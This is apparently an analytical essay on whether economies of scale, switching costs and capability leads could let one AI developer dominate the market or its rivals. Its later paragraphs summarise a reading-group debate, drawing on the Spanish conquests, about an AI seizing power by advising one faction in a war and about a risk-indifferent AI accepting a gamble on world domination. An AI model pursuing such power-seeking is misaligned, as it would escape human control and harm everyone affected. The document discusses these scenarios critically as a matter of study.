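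The follower in the example could also save money by settling for an older model. If it spends $5 billion on research instead of $20 billion, its research costs $200 per customer, the same as the leader's. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, the follower could match the leader's model for a quarter of the cost after nine to 15 months. Economies of scale make it hard for a smaller company to stay at the frontier, but they don't necessarily stop it from selling a good, slightly older product at a competitive price.

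A bigger market doesn't necessarily make room for more companies at the frontier, because developers tend to spend their extra revenue on more ambitious models. OpenAI's spending on compute is set to roughly triple in 2026. If the best model always cost $20 billion to develop, more companies could afford one as sales grew. But if the cost of competing rises as fast as the market, only a few companies will be able to afford it, however large the market becomes. This makes a small group of leaders likely, though one company would need a further advantage to lead alone.

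### Will one company take the market?

Customers can often switch between AI models easily. Most models accept requests in ordinary language, so a customer can send the same request to another company and compare the answers. A software company that buys access through a marketplace may only have to change a setting. Easy switching limits how much a leader can charge, especially when open-weight models are a few months behind and anyone with suitable chips can sell access to them.

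Price competition could still leave fewer companies in the market. Once a developer has trained a model, it makes sense to sell access at any price above the cost of running it. If every developer does this, prices may fall too low to pay for the next model, and those with the least money will drop out.

Some rivals can afford to lose money for a long time. Google and Meta can pay for AI with their advertising profits. Large cloud companies have a reason to support more than one developer, because a sole supplier could demand better terms. Governments may keep a national developer in business even if it never makes a profit. The Chinese government, for example, is unlikely to let its economy depend on one American company. Competition authorities can also block a merger or stop a dominant company from forcing customers to buy its other products.

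Switching AI suppliers may become harder as AI takes on longer jobs. An assistant used in an office for two years may have built up records of its files, clients and unwritten rules, which a replacement would have to build up again. If customers can't transfer those records to another supplier, a company with an early lead in sales could keep its customers even after a competitor develops a better model.

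Revenue figures are a poor guide to whether one company is taking over. Private developers don't have to publish audited accounts, and press reports usually give annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company's revenue grows by 10% a month, multiplying the latest month by 12 gives about 60% more than the company earned over the past year. Spending commitments are also uncertain, since a company may cancel or delay them.

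### What power over rivals would require

A company with the best model or the most customers could become very rich and influential without being able to dictate to governments or other developers. To gain that power, it would have to use its lead to get something its rivals couldn't take back, such as control of their computers or a military advantage. A large gap in capability makes this more plausible, so the feedback from AI to AI research is more worrying than economies of scale, which mainly affect market share. However, profits from economies of scale can pay for the chips that the feedback needs.

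Members of Grace's reading group looked for a historical precedent in the Spanish conquest of the Americas. JoshuaFox pointed out that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases killed many of the Spaniards' opponents, that the Spaniards captured enemy leaders, and that many local rebels joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI might take power in a similar way, by advising one human faction in a war against others.

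The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas show that a small force can defeat a much larger one without out-producing the world. But the Aztecs and Incas had never faced European weapons, whereas an AI developer's closest rivals would understand its technology and have something similar a few months later. They would also have time to prepare if they saw the danger coming. The conquests are therefore better evidence that surprise and alliances can multiply power than that a six-month lead in AI would be enough to defeat rivals.

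A leader might also choose not to gamble. Another member, Larks, suggested that the United States probably wouldn't have accepted an even chance of dominating the world or being destroyed, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept one.

Gan assumes that arriving first is valuable instead of deriving it. In the paper on competing developers, half of what is at stake is a commercial prize for leadership. In the paper on rival countries, each country values strategic control four times as much as everything else it gains by surviving, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. The models can be used to work out how developers or countries would behave if they believed in such a prize, but not to show that it exists.

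Christiano doubted that a company could dominate the world, but he accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that the time needed to gain such a lead could keep shrinking if progress accelerated. A government already has an army, can tax an entire economy, and can order its companies to share what they know. A leading developer approaching such power would probably attract its own government's attention first, and might end up working for the state or under its control.
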